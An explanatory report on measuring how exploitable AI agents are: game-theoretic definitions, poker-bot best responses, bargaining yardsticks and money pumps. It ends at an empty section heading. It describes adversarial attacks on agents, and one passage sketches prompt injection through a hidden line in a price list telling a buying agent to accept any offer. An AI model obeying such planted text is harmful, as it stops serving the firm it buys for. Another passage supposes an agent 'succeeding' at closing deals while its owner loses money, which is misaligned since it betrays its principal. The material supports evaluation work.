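# Exploitability of AI agents: how easily other agents can manipulate them, and how to measure it

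## What does it mean for one agent to be exploitable by another?

An AI agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions, often on behalf of a person or company. It is exploitable to the extent that another agent, acting within the rules of their interaction, can steer it into outcomes that benefit the other agent and harm the first one or whoever it acts for. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Computer poker researchers later developed a way to calculate how exploitable a particular program is.

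Suppose a small firm lets a software agent buy its office supplies. The agent bargains sensibly with most sellers, but it always raises its bid by 10% after three refusals in a row. A seller who has dealt with it a few dozen times, or practised overnight on a copy of it, will refuse three times however good the bid is. The seller doesn't lie or break any rules, but the firm overpays, and the problem doesn't show up in its results with any other supplier. In this report, the buying agent is the *target*, any agent it deals with is a *counterparty*, and an *attacker* is a counterparty that someone has picked or trained to gain from the target.

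### Policies, payoffs and equilibrium

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a guide to a software library for research on games, defines it as a function that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. A policy can therefore be random. For example, a poker policy may bluff one time in five with a certain hand. An attacker who has studied the policy knows this rate but still doesn't know whether a particular bet is a bluff.

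A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. In a *zero-sum game*, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one side's gain equals the other's loss. In a *general-sum game*, such as most trade, payoffs don't have to add up to zero, so both sides may gain or both may lose. It is much less obvious what should count as exploitation in general-sum games.

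A *best response* to a fixed policy is a policy that earns the most against it. An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

Two-player zero-sum games have a further property that makes exploitability easy to define. Each such game has a *value*, which is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee itself and that the second player can prevent it from exceeding. This follows from the minimax theorem, which *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) restates. An equilibrium policy secures at least this value against any opponent, even one who knows the policy. If a target earns less than the value against some opponent, the shortfall is therefore due to its policy and not to the game.

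### The standard measure

The *shortfall* of a policy is the value of the game minus what the policy earns against its best response. In the notation of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, lightly adapted,

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - u_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

where $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s policy, $b(\pi_i)$ the opponent's best response to it, $u_i$ the average payoff to player $i$, and $v_i^*$ the value of the game to that player. The sum of the players' shortfalls has the name *NashConv*. Exploitability is usually NashConv divided by the number of players, and it reaches zero only at an equilibrium.

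NashConv can be computed for a large zero-sum game even though the game's value may not be known. The two players' values cancel, so NashConv equals the sum of what two best responders would win, one playing against each player's policy. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) gives a practical reason for dividing this sum by two. Poker players swap seats after every hand, so any seat advantage cancels out over a pair of hands, and half the sum is the agent's average loss per hand to an opponent who plays perfectly against it.

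### A worked example

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game treats both players alike, so its value is 0. Suppose also that one player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, averaging 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average −0.25. Mixing the three moves only averages these results, so always playing paper is the best response. Against it, the rock-heavy player averages −0.25, a shortfall of 0.25 from the game's value.

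In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time will win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie a third against any opponent, on average. This uniform policy is the game's equilibrium, and its shortfall is 0. But it only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win a point every round.

Many papers define NashConv as the sum of the players' deviation gains, where a player's deviation gain is how much it would gain by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stays fixed. In a two-player zero-sum game, the deviation gains add up to the same total as the shortfalls, but the split between the players can differ. When the rock-heavy player faces the uniform one, the rock-heavy player gains nothing by switching, because nothing beats uniform play. The uniform player could gain 0.25 by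 switching to paper. To find out which of two agents has the weakness, one should therefore compare their shortfalls rather than their deviation gains.

Authors also disagree about the last step, the division. Timbers and colleagues average over the players, as do Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give the name exploitability to the undivided sum in two-player games, and Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, do the same. Ganzfried takes the larger of the two shortfalls, and for more players the largest single gain from deviating, a definition that *Learning Rational Strategies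 for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shares. The choice changes the figures even in rock-paper-scissors:

| Convention | Rock-heavy player against uniform player | Rock-heavy policy in both seats |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the shortfalls | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Sum of the shortfalls | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Largest shortfall | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These conventions are all valid, but a reader who compares figures across papers can be off by a factor of two. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which tried to reproduce published results, had to choose one convention because some of the original papers reported exploitability and others reported NashConv.

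### From game theory to poker

John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, was thinking about poker early on. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a report on the poker program of that name, quotes him as saying that "real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Poker players can't see each other's cards, and a player who bets predictably loses money. The programs that entered the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which started in 2006, mostly tried to approximate an equilibrium, but for years their makers could not tell how close they had come, because the game was too large. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have a fixed size, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states, and Johanson and colleagues estimated that just visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states a second.

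Johanson and colleagues cut the calculation to 76 days of processor time, or little more than one day on 72 processors, by reusing intermediate results across hands that look the same to the opponent. Four years later, a program called Cepheus played the same game so close to equilibrium that a best response could win only about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. The no-limit version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for anyone to compute a best response. Researchers instead search for a good attacker, which gives a lower bound on exploitability.

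### Why win rates and rankings cannot stand in for it

A win rate averages over the opponents an agent happened to meet, while exploitability depends on the worst opponent the rules allow, even if no such opponent has ever appeared. The two measures can therefore rank agents differently. In a tournament where every opponent always plays scissors, the rock-heavy player averages 0.25 a round and the uniform player averages zero, so the exploitable player finishes ahead.

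Johanson and colleagues measured how much each of seven poker programs from the 2010 competition would lose to its best response, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. On that scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win 50. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, would lose 300. Hyperborean.IRO would lose only 135, although it had lost to Rockhopper by 3, with a margin of error of 2. PULPO would lose 399, yet it won the event that ranked programs by their total winnings against the whole field. Its designers had accepted a more exploitable policy to get better results against weak players. That choice was sensible for the event but would be a poor one against an attacker with a copy of the program.

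No-limit poker shows wider gaps. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found that each competition program they tested would lose more than 3,180 on the same scale, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The least exploitable of them, Act1, had lost its direct match to another program, Slumbot. Moravčík and colleagues call that match a statistical tie, within 20 thousandths of a big blind, but list Act1 as less exploitable by about 1,300. The size of that difference is uncertain because both programs' figures are lower bounds from a limited search. It shrinks to about 700 if we use the worst result that Moravčík and colleagues list for each program. Even so, the head-to-head result gives no reason to expect a difference of either size.

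Rating systems such as Elo, which turn match results into one number per player, have the same problem and another one. They assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. This assumption fails when strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Li and colleagues avoid Elo in their comparison of game-playing algorithms because such cycles make its ratings unreliable. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon, shows that even top-rated agents can be highly exploitable. It trained a separate attacker solely against the top-rated agent in each of four settings. After three million training steps, all four attackers won about 100% of their games. Yet the benchmark's best agent had won matches against a human world championship qualifier.

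Two agents can be equally exploitable even if one's weakness is much harder to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move, since a perfect opponent beats both every time, although the first program is better. They suggest also recording how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win, which indicates how hard the weakness is to find.

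### What exploitability is not

An agent's exploitability is different from its skill at exploiting others, as the uniform player's tie with "always rock" suggests. Timbers and colleagues measured the difference in Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck. They took a policy that was within about 0.00001 of unexploitable and played it against a badly trained opponent that was more exploitable than random play. The policy won only 30% of what a best response would have won. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, the same method won 87%, so the shortfall depends heavily on the game.

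What makes an agent good at exploiting others can also make it exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper wins every round against one that always plays rock, but loses every round to one that always plays scissors. In a 2017 study of Leduc poker by Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, agents trained against a varied collection of opponents won more from a set of fixed programs than agents trained against the average of past play, but were more exploitable. Li and colleagues found the same tension in programs written by a language model. Adding a component that guesses an opponent's hidden cards from its actions raised exploitability in Leduc poker from 0.91 to 1.21. They attribute the rise to deception, since an opponent can choose actions that lead the program to guess wrong.

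*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent trained to profit from weak play, and tests whether this training made the agent easy to exploit by playing it against an equilibrium policy. In Leduc poker, the agent came close to breaking even. This suggests that the agent is generally competent, but it is weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against the equilibrium policy, yet loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper.

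Exploiting an agent is different from exploiting a software flaw. In computer security, an exploit makes a program do something its designers did not permit, such as revealing a password file. Here, an attacker makes only legal moves, and the target's code runs exactly as written. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a Go program modelled on AlphaZero, a system that learns by playing itself. The attacker kept playing until the board was nearly full. Both sides then passed and the attacker won, although until then the program had estimated that it was certain to win. The weakness was in the program's learned judgement of when passing is safe, so fixing bugs in its code would not have removed it. Whether an agent is exploitable also depends on the rules. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and awarded the game to the program, but the computer scoring left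 them on the board.

Prompt injection is text written to look like an instruction, so that a language model obeys someone other than its user. If the office-supplies seller had hidden a line in its price list telling the buying agent to accept any offer, and the agent had complied, it would have stopped working for the firm. The seller who refuses three times doesn't change the agent's instructions. The agent still tries to buy cheaply but does it badly, so it needs a better way of bargaining rather than a filter for hidden commands. The distinction is less clear when agents negotiate in ordinary language. "Another buyer has offered more" may be false and is meant to change what the agent does, but it is also a normal thing to say in a negotiation. Whether a loss to such a message counts as exploitation depends on whether the rules of the interaction allow bluffing, which whoever runs the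 test has to decide before the bargaining starts.

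## What counts as exploitation when both sides can gain?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who maximizes its own winnings also maximizes the target's losses, because every point one side wins is a point the other loses. The game also has a single value, which sets what the target should have earned. Most jobs people would give an AI agent, such as buying, hiring or scheduling, lack both features. A seller who profits from a sale may also leave the buyer better off, and game theory gives no single figure for what the buyer should have gained.

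### What NashConv measures outside zero-sum games

Researchers can still measure players' incentives to deviate in a general-sum game, but they disagree about what to call the result. Ganzfried notes that the term exploitability traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games, but uses it in larger games to mean the most that any one player could gain by deviating. *Preference-CFR* (2024), a paper on game-solving algorithms, drops the term for multiplayer games and instead uses NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating. Both measure the incentive to change policy, not the harm that any player suffers.

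The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Pair of policies | Payoffs | NashConv |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 4 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 0 and 5 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 0 |

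Only the mixed pair contains a victim, yet its NashConv is lower than that of the pair in which both do well. The mixed pair's NashConv is 1 because the cooperator would gain 1 by defecting too, while the defector could not gain by switching. NashConv is still a good check on how close a set of policies is to equilibrium, but it ranks these pairs in the wrong order if used as a measure of harm.

### Spite and profit

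Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller's cost is 60. Any price in between leaves both better off and splits a surplus of 40 between them. If they don't agree on a price, both gain 0. Sellers in this market usually charge 85, so the buyer gains 15 and the seller gains 25.

A seller does the most damage to a sensible buyer by refusing every offer, which leaves both with nothing. No bargaining skill helps against such a seller, so every buyer that never pays more than 100 has the same worst case. A test built on this opponent therefore gives a shrewd buyer the same score as one that pays 99 to anyone who asks.

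A *spiteful* attacker minimises the target's payoff whatever the cost to itself, while a *profit-seeking* attacker maximises its own payoff and is indifferent to the target's. If $\pi$ is the target's policy, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of permitted attackers, and $u_T$ and $u_A$ the payoffs of target and attacker, the two choose

$$a_{\text{spite}} \in \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} u_T(\pi, a), \qquad a_{\text{profit}} \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} u_A(\pi, a).$$

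In a zero-sum game, $u_A = -u_T$, so maximizing one's own gain is the same as minimizing the other side's. In trade, the two often differ. A seller might insist on 95 instead of 85, knowing that this buyer will walk away half the time. The buyer's average gain falls from 15 to 2.5, but the seller's also falls, from 25 to 17.5, so a profit-seeking seller would charge 85.

In ordinary usage, "exploitation" tends to mean taking advantage of someone for gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Exploitation* (2001) contrasts medical students whose teachers insult them with interns who work long hours for low pay. The insults are abuse rather than exploitation, because nobody gains from them in any normal sense. Hospitals or patients plausibly do gain from the interns' cheap labour, so "exploitation" fits that case. It is less clear whether the gain has to materialise. Philosophers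 can reasonably disagree about whether a sweatshop owner exploits people by working them ruthlessly to make a product that turns out to be worthless.

Spiteful opponents are still useful in theory. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) computes how much an agent could earn by breaking from an agreed policy if all the others then joined forces to punish it. It models this as a zero-sum game between the agent and the punishers, even though the underlying game is general-sum. Some attackers that seem spiteful are also profiting elsewhere. For example, a rival firm might send a seller to waste the buyer's time and keep the buyer out of the market. A tester who expects such rivals can still use a profit-seeking attacker by adding the outside gain to its payoff.

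Two policies may earn a profit-seeking attacker the same amount while one leaves the target with 15 and the other with 0. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. In other games, the tester needs a rule for ties, and the cautious rule is to assume the attacker chooses the policy that is worse for the target.

### Five yardsticks for one purchase

The choice of attacker determines the target's outcome, but we still need a yardstick for what the target should have gained. At prices of 80, 95 and 110, the buyer's gain is 20, 5 and −10. Here is how far each gain falls short of five possible yardsticks. A negative number means that the buyer did better than the yardstick.

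| Yardstick | Buyer's gain by that yardstick | Price 80 | Price 95 | Price 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | 0 | −20 | −5 | 10 |
| Guaranteed (maximin) payoff | 0 | −20 | −5 | 10 |
| Ordinary counterparty, price 85 | 15 | −5 | 10 | 25 |
| Equilibrium payoff | 0 to 40 | −20 to 20 | −5 to 35 | 10 to 50 |
| Equal split, price 80 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

The *outside option* is what an agent gets by walking away. It is often easy to establish, and a result below it is hard to excuse, since a buyer that pays 110 would have done better not to buy. But it is a very weak standard. An agent that always pays 99 meets it, and so does a useless agent that refuses every offer. Misfortune can also make the outside option worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a traveller, robbed on holiday, who needs cash at once and will take $100 for a phone that might fetch $1,000 with more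 time. Measured from the outside option, a sale at $110 counts as a gain.

The *maximin* payoff is the most that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the counterparty does. In a two-player zero-sum game it equals the value of the game, so it is a natural way to extend the standard measure. For the buyer, it equals the outside option, because a buyer can't force anyone to sell. If a law bound the seller to honour a listed price of 90, the buyer could guarantee itself 10 while the outside option stayed at 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, which neither player can leave, defecting guarantees 1, so a cooperator who meets a defector gets 1 less than it could have guaranteed itself. The weakness of maximin is that it assumes the counterparty is trying to harm the agent. Few trading partners are, so an agent can meet its guarantee and still do much worse than it should.

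Comparison with an *ordinary counterparty* comes closest to capturing what a firm would complain about, which is that its agent pays more to a seller who has studied it than to one who hasn't. At a price of 95, the agent's shortfall on this measure is 10. It is hard to decide who counts as ordinary. If the tester uses the agent's own past results as the baseline, a buyer that pays 99 to everybody shows no shortfall at 99. Using the price that competent buyers pay avoids this problem, but the measure then mixes general incompetence with weakness against a particular attacker.

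Market prices also change for reasons other than exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a tract in which John Locke held that the just price is the market price at the place of sale. A merchant could therefore charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near famine than in Ostend in a normal year, but could not justly charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sold for 100. A tester likewise needs to distinguish a price that has risen for everyone from one that someone has raised for a single buyer.

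An *equilibrium payoff* works well as a benchmark in two-player zero-sum games, where a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Bargaining has many equilibria with different payoffs. Suppose both sides secretly write down a price and trade at the average, provided the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's. If both write 95, neither can gain by changing its figure alone. A lower bid or a higher asking price loses the sale, while a higher bid or a lower asking price gives the side that changed its figure a worse price. The same holds for every price from 60 to 100, so the buyer's equilibrium gain can be anything from 0 to 40. Equilibrium payoffs also depend on the bargaining procedure. If one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, standard theory gives that side nearly the whole surplus.

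The remaining standard is *fair division*. An equal split of the surplus puts the price at 80. The Nash bargaining solution selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If both sides value each unit of money equally, that price is also 80, where the product is 400, compared with 375 at 85 and 175 at 95. By this standard, a buyer who pays the ordinary price of 85 loses 5, so a tester would find exploitation in a market where everybody pays the same price. The tester also has to know the seller's cost, which a real buyer rarely knows.

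An equal-division standard, which defines exploitation as taking more than half of the surplus, can also give odd results. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water and values staying alive at $1 million. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's arithmetic, the hiker gets about 99.9% of the surplus and the seller only 0.1%, so under this standard the hiker is exploiting the seller.

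A buyer who pays 110 loses by all five yardsticks. Philosophers have long disagreed over cases like a price of 95, where the buyer gains, but less than usual. Tormey, whose 1974 definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that "for the exploiter to gain, the exploitee must lose". Many later writers accept that exploitation can benefit both sides and still be unfair. The two views differ less than they seem to, because the buyer at 95 gains compared with no deal and loses compared with a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the choice of baseline probably matters little to the overall moral verdict. But it matters a great deal to measurement, because the same purchase at 95 scores anywhere from −5 to 35, and an exploitability score means little unless the tester names the yardstick.

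### A relation with four parts

Exploitability is therefore a relation between a target, an interaction, a class of permitted attackers and a yardstick. In symbols, with $G$ for the interaction and $y$ for the payoff that the yardstick assigns to the target,

$$E(\pi;\, G, \mathcal{A}, y) = y - u_T(\pi, a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the attacker in $\mathcal{A}$ that earns the most, or the one that does the most damage if the tester has chosen to study spite.

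The target includes everything that shapes its decisions, such as its instructions, its memory and any spending limit. Its payoff should normally be that of the person or firm it acts for. A buying agent trained to close deals might "succeed" by buying at 110 even though its owner loses 10. The interaction covers what both sides may do and see, including how many rounds they have, whether they can walk away, and whether they may bluff.

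An agent's exploitability depends on the attacker's knowledge and resources. A seller who meets the buying agent once may get 85, while a seller who has practised on a copy of it, and learned that it raises its bid after three refusals, may get 95. If the ordinary price is 85, the agent's exploitability is 0 against the first seller and 10 against the second. Both figures are correct, but an owner who keeps the agent's workings secret may care more about the first.

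Adding attackers to the permitted class never lowers exploitability in zero-sum games, or in any game where the attackers are spiteful. It can lower exploitability when the attackers seek profit. Suppose the best seller in a small class earns 35 by charging 95, which leaves the buyer with a gain of 5. A seller outside that class has studied the buyer more closely and noticed that it needs the item quickly. Fast delivery costs this seller an extra 5 and is worth an extra 30 to the buyer. If this seller charges 110 with fast delivery, it earns 45 and the buyer gains 20. Adding this seller to the class therefore lowers the buyer's exploitability, because the most profitable attacker now leaves the buyer better off. Since a more capable attacker isn't necessarily more harmful, a tester has to record the target's payoff as well as the attacker's profit.

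### The money pump

Philosophers used exploitability as a test long before anyone applied it to software. In a *money pump*, an agent pays an exploiter a small fee for each of a series of trades it wants, and ends up with what it had at the start, minus the fees. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on decision theory, opens with a job offer in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A because the pay difference between them is large. The candidate starts with A, and a corrupt dean offers a switch to C for a $20 bribe, then to B for another $20, then back to A for another $20. After accepting all three, the candidate has A again, is $60 poorer, and still prefers C.

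The traditional conclusion was that cyclic preferences like these are irrational because they leave their owner open to this treatment. The main reply is that the candidate can anticipate this. The philosopher Frederic Schick wrote in 1986 that a person who sees "which way the wind is blowing" can reject an offer and stop the pump.

Rabinowicz worked this out in *Money Pump with Foresight* by reasoning backwards from the last trade. If the dean made the third offer, the candidate would accept it, preferring A after $60 in bribes to B after $40. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave the candidate with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave the candidate with C after a single $20 bribe. The candidate prefers C on those terms and would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, the candidate accepts the first offer, pays $20 for C, which they prefer to A, and stops there.

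But Rabinowicz also found a money pump that works even on a candidate who looks ahead. Suppose the dean will make exactly three offers and will repeat any offer the candidate refuses. The candidate will accept the last offer, whatever it is, so refusing an earlier one only reduces the number of trades by one. A candidate who refuses the first offer will end up with B and be $40 poorer, while one who accepts it will end up with A and be $60 poorer. The candidate prefers A to B even for an extra $20, so accepting is the better choice each time, and the dean collects all $60.

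Critics of this argument object that reasoning backwards requires the candidate to trust their own future rationality even after just making an irrational move. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer that this worry doesn't arise when every choice the reasoning recommends ends the sequence. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, the candidate can either pay to keep A, which ends the sequence, or go on. If they go on, they can either take B, which also ends it, or continue to a final choice between C and A. The candidate would take C over A at the end, so the second choice is in effect between B and C, and they would take B. The first choice is therefore between paying for A and getting B, and the candidate pays, even though A was available for free at the end.

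A successful money pump may not prove that its victim is irrational. Rabinowicz compares it with the case of someone who has good reason to expect that brainwashing will make them too sceptical of some claim. That person is right not to trust their future opinion. A bookmaker can still exploit their well-founded beliefs by offering a series of bets, each attractive when offered, that together guarantee a loss.

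Everyone in this debate accepts that the exploiter must not know anything relevant that the victim doesn't, because losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. Tests of AI agents usually drop this condition. An attacker that has practised on a copy of a buying agent knows a great deal that the agent doesn't, so its success may show only that the agent lacked information. The firm still loses money, so exploitability is worth measuring, though not as a test of how well the agent reasons.

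### Judging by outcome or by process

So far a tactic has counted as exploitation because of its result. Many people would instead judge it by how the attacker got that result. Suppose a seller raises the price from 85 to 95 by refusing three times, by inventing a rival buyer, or by threatening to block the buyer from future sales. The buyer loses 10 in every case, but only the invented rival is a lie, and only the threat adds a penalty for saying no.

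The best case for judging by outcome is that the agent's owner bears the loss whatever tactic caused it. A tester can also usually read the outcome from the accounts. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) trains attackers on their own profit alone and keeps any tactic that is profitable, so nobody has to list forbidden tricks beforehand or judge transcripts afterwards.

It would be hard to list everything that counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews three ways to define it and finds counterexamples to each. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which the victim can easily notice. A broader version counts any non-rational influence, which would include dressing up for a job interview. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out peer pressure. Most of those who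 define it as pressure claim to cover only some forms of manipulation.

A strong argument for judging exploitation by *process* is that it counts failed attempts. A lie that the buyer sees through today does no harm, but it may work tomorrow or on another buyer. A process definition also lets people agree on rules before they know who will gain. A seller can tell in advance whether a message would break a rule against deception, but not whether the buyer will regret the purchase. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that try to sway one another, defines three processes. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning. Deception feeds the target false information, and coercion threatens and harms it.

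Some definitions combine process and outcome. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses four criteria: the system's incentives, its intent, how covert the influence is, and the harm that results. The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes. It bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

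Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both process and outcome in experiments with 10,101 people, in which a language model argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. They measured process by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and outcome by changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. The targets were people, so the result may not carry over to AI agents, but it is a reason not to use a count of suspicious messages as an estimate of loss. The outcome measure may also include people who were convinced by a good argument, so the researchers call it persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

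Exploitability has to be measured by outcome, because the concept is about loss. The tester can account for process by setting the rules and choosing which attackers to permit. For example, the tester can run the same purchase once with sellers who may lie and once with sellers who may not. If the ordinary price is 85, the best liar gets 95 and the best honest seller gets 88, the buyer overpays by 10 in the first test and by 3 in the second. Lying then accounts for 7 of the 10, so checking sellers' claims would help more than teaching the agent to haggle.

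### The agent nobody can influence

An agent's *susceptibility* is how far its beliefs or decisions shift under another agent's influence. This includes shifts that help the agent, so building it to ignore everything other agents tell it would reduce its susceptibility to zero but could also make it miss good deals. For example, a seller may truthfully explain that an item will last twice as long as the buyer assumed, which raises its value to the buyer from 100 to 130. A buyer that listens can pay 105 and gain 25, while one that ignores the explanation rejects that price and gains nothing.

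An agent that ignores messages can still be exploited. Suppose it buys whenever the price is 85 or less and disregards everything else. An honest seller's warning that the item is faulty has no effect, and a dishonest seller can repeatedly sell it worthless items at 84. Smith and colleagues note that influence between agents is often benign or desirable, as when they negotiate a deal that suits both or correct each other's mistakes, and they want safeguards that allow this kind of influence.

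In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that never responds to the other player's moves does poorly against some partners. If it always cooperates, a defector takes 5 points every round and leaves it with 0. If it always defects, it is guaranteed at least 1 point a round, but it gives up the 3 points a round it could have earned with a partner willing to cooperate for as long as it did. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, describe an agent that is robust against exploitation as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent won't cooperate.

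## How is the most damaging opponent found when it cannot be computed?

If a tester holds the target's policy fixed, finding its most damaging opponent becomes a problem with only one decision-maker. The target still acts, but the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and look for the best way to act there. This is the standard problem in planning and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Later attacks on superhuman Go programs treat the target the same way, as do searches for prompts that make language-model agents lose money.

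Take the buying agent that raises its bid by 10% after three refusals in a row. Suppose it opens at 80, never bids above 100, and has a 5% chance of going elsewhere after each refusal. The item costs the seller 60.

| Refusals before accepting | Bid | Chance the buyer is still there | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 80 | 95% | 19.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 90% | 18.1 |
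| 3 | 88 | 86% | 24.0 |
| 4 | 88 | 81% | 22.8 |
| 5 | 88 | 77% | 21.7 |
| 6 | 96.8 | 74% | 27.1 |

A seller who can read the buyer's code works through these cases and refuses six times. More refusals would gain nothing, because the next increase would exceed the buyer's limit. A seller who can only experiment may refuse once or twice, see profits fall, go back to accepting the first bid, and conclude that the buyer has no weakness.

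### Exact calculation and where it stops

In a small game, a computer can find the best response by working backwards from the ends of the game. Johanson and colleagues describe the usual procedure for poker. The computer goes through every situation the attacker could face and tracks how likely the target is to have reached it with each possible hand. At the end of each line of play, it weights the possible results by those probabilities, then passes the values back towards the start. It adds the values up where the target or the deck acts. Where the attacker acts, it keeps the highest value, choosing one action for all the hidden hands the attacker cannot tell apart. The value at the start is what a best response wins.

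Computing the most damaging opponent exactly takes at least one visit to every state of the game, so Johanson and colleagues needed shortcuts for limit Texas hold'em. They walked through the public events of a hand, meaning the bets and the face-up cards, and looked up the target's policy once for all the hands the attacker might hold, up to 1,326. They estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. Treating deals that differ only by swapping suits as the same made the game tree 21.5 times smaller. They split the remaining work into 24,570 independent pieces, each of which took about four and a half minutes to compute.

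Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, made it practical to calculate exploitability exactly for five more games. These are a version of Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The largest has 29 billion states, and each calculation takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware. Their software represents the game by each player's own sequences of actions, which takes about a thousandth of the space of the full game tree. Before this, most papers in the field reported exact figures only for games like Leduc poker, which has 936 situations that a player can tell apart. Rudolph and colleagues consider such games poor stand-ins for large ones, because doing well in Leduc means getting a few familiar situations almost exactly right, while in a large game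 the agent mostly faces situations it has never seen.

Exact figures can also overturn accepted views. Across 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that methods specialised for games with hidden information did no better than simple, general-purpose learning methods, and often did worse. Many researchers had believed that the simple methods fail in these games.

Exact calculation is still the norm where it is feasible. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, query a trained network at every situation a player can distinguish and calculate NashConv from its outputs. Li and colleagues computed exact exploitability in two small poker games and Liar's Dice for game-playing programs that a language model had written. They had not selected the programs for low exploitability, so this was an independent check. In Leduc poker, the evolved search method was less exploitable with 100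 simulated games per move than a standard method was with 1,000. But a component that guesses hidden information from an opponent's actions raised exploitability in Liar's Dice from 0.47 to 0.57, and a similar component also raised it in Leduc. The exact check covered only three games, compared with more than 400 in the tournaments.

Exact computation soon becomes impractical, even for toy games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 3×3 was the largest board on which hidden-move Hex could be evaluated exactly within a reasonable computing budget. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, even more than no-limit hold'em, so visiting each one is infeasible.

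Calculating the best response in a simplified version of the game is easier, but it can greatly underestimate how much an opponent could win in the full game. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every possible hand but whose strategy covered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. A best response limited to the same four actions would win 0.09 big blinds per hand. An attacker with 56 bet sizes won 2.403, because the program treated each unfamiliar bet as if it were a similar one covered by its strategy. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that their policies kept getting closer to equilibrium in the simplified game as training went on, but after an early improvement slowly became more exploitable in the full game.

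### Local best response

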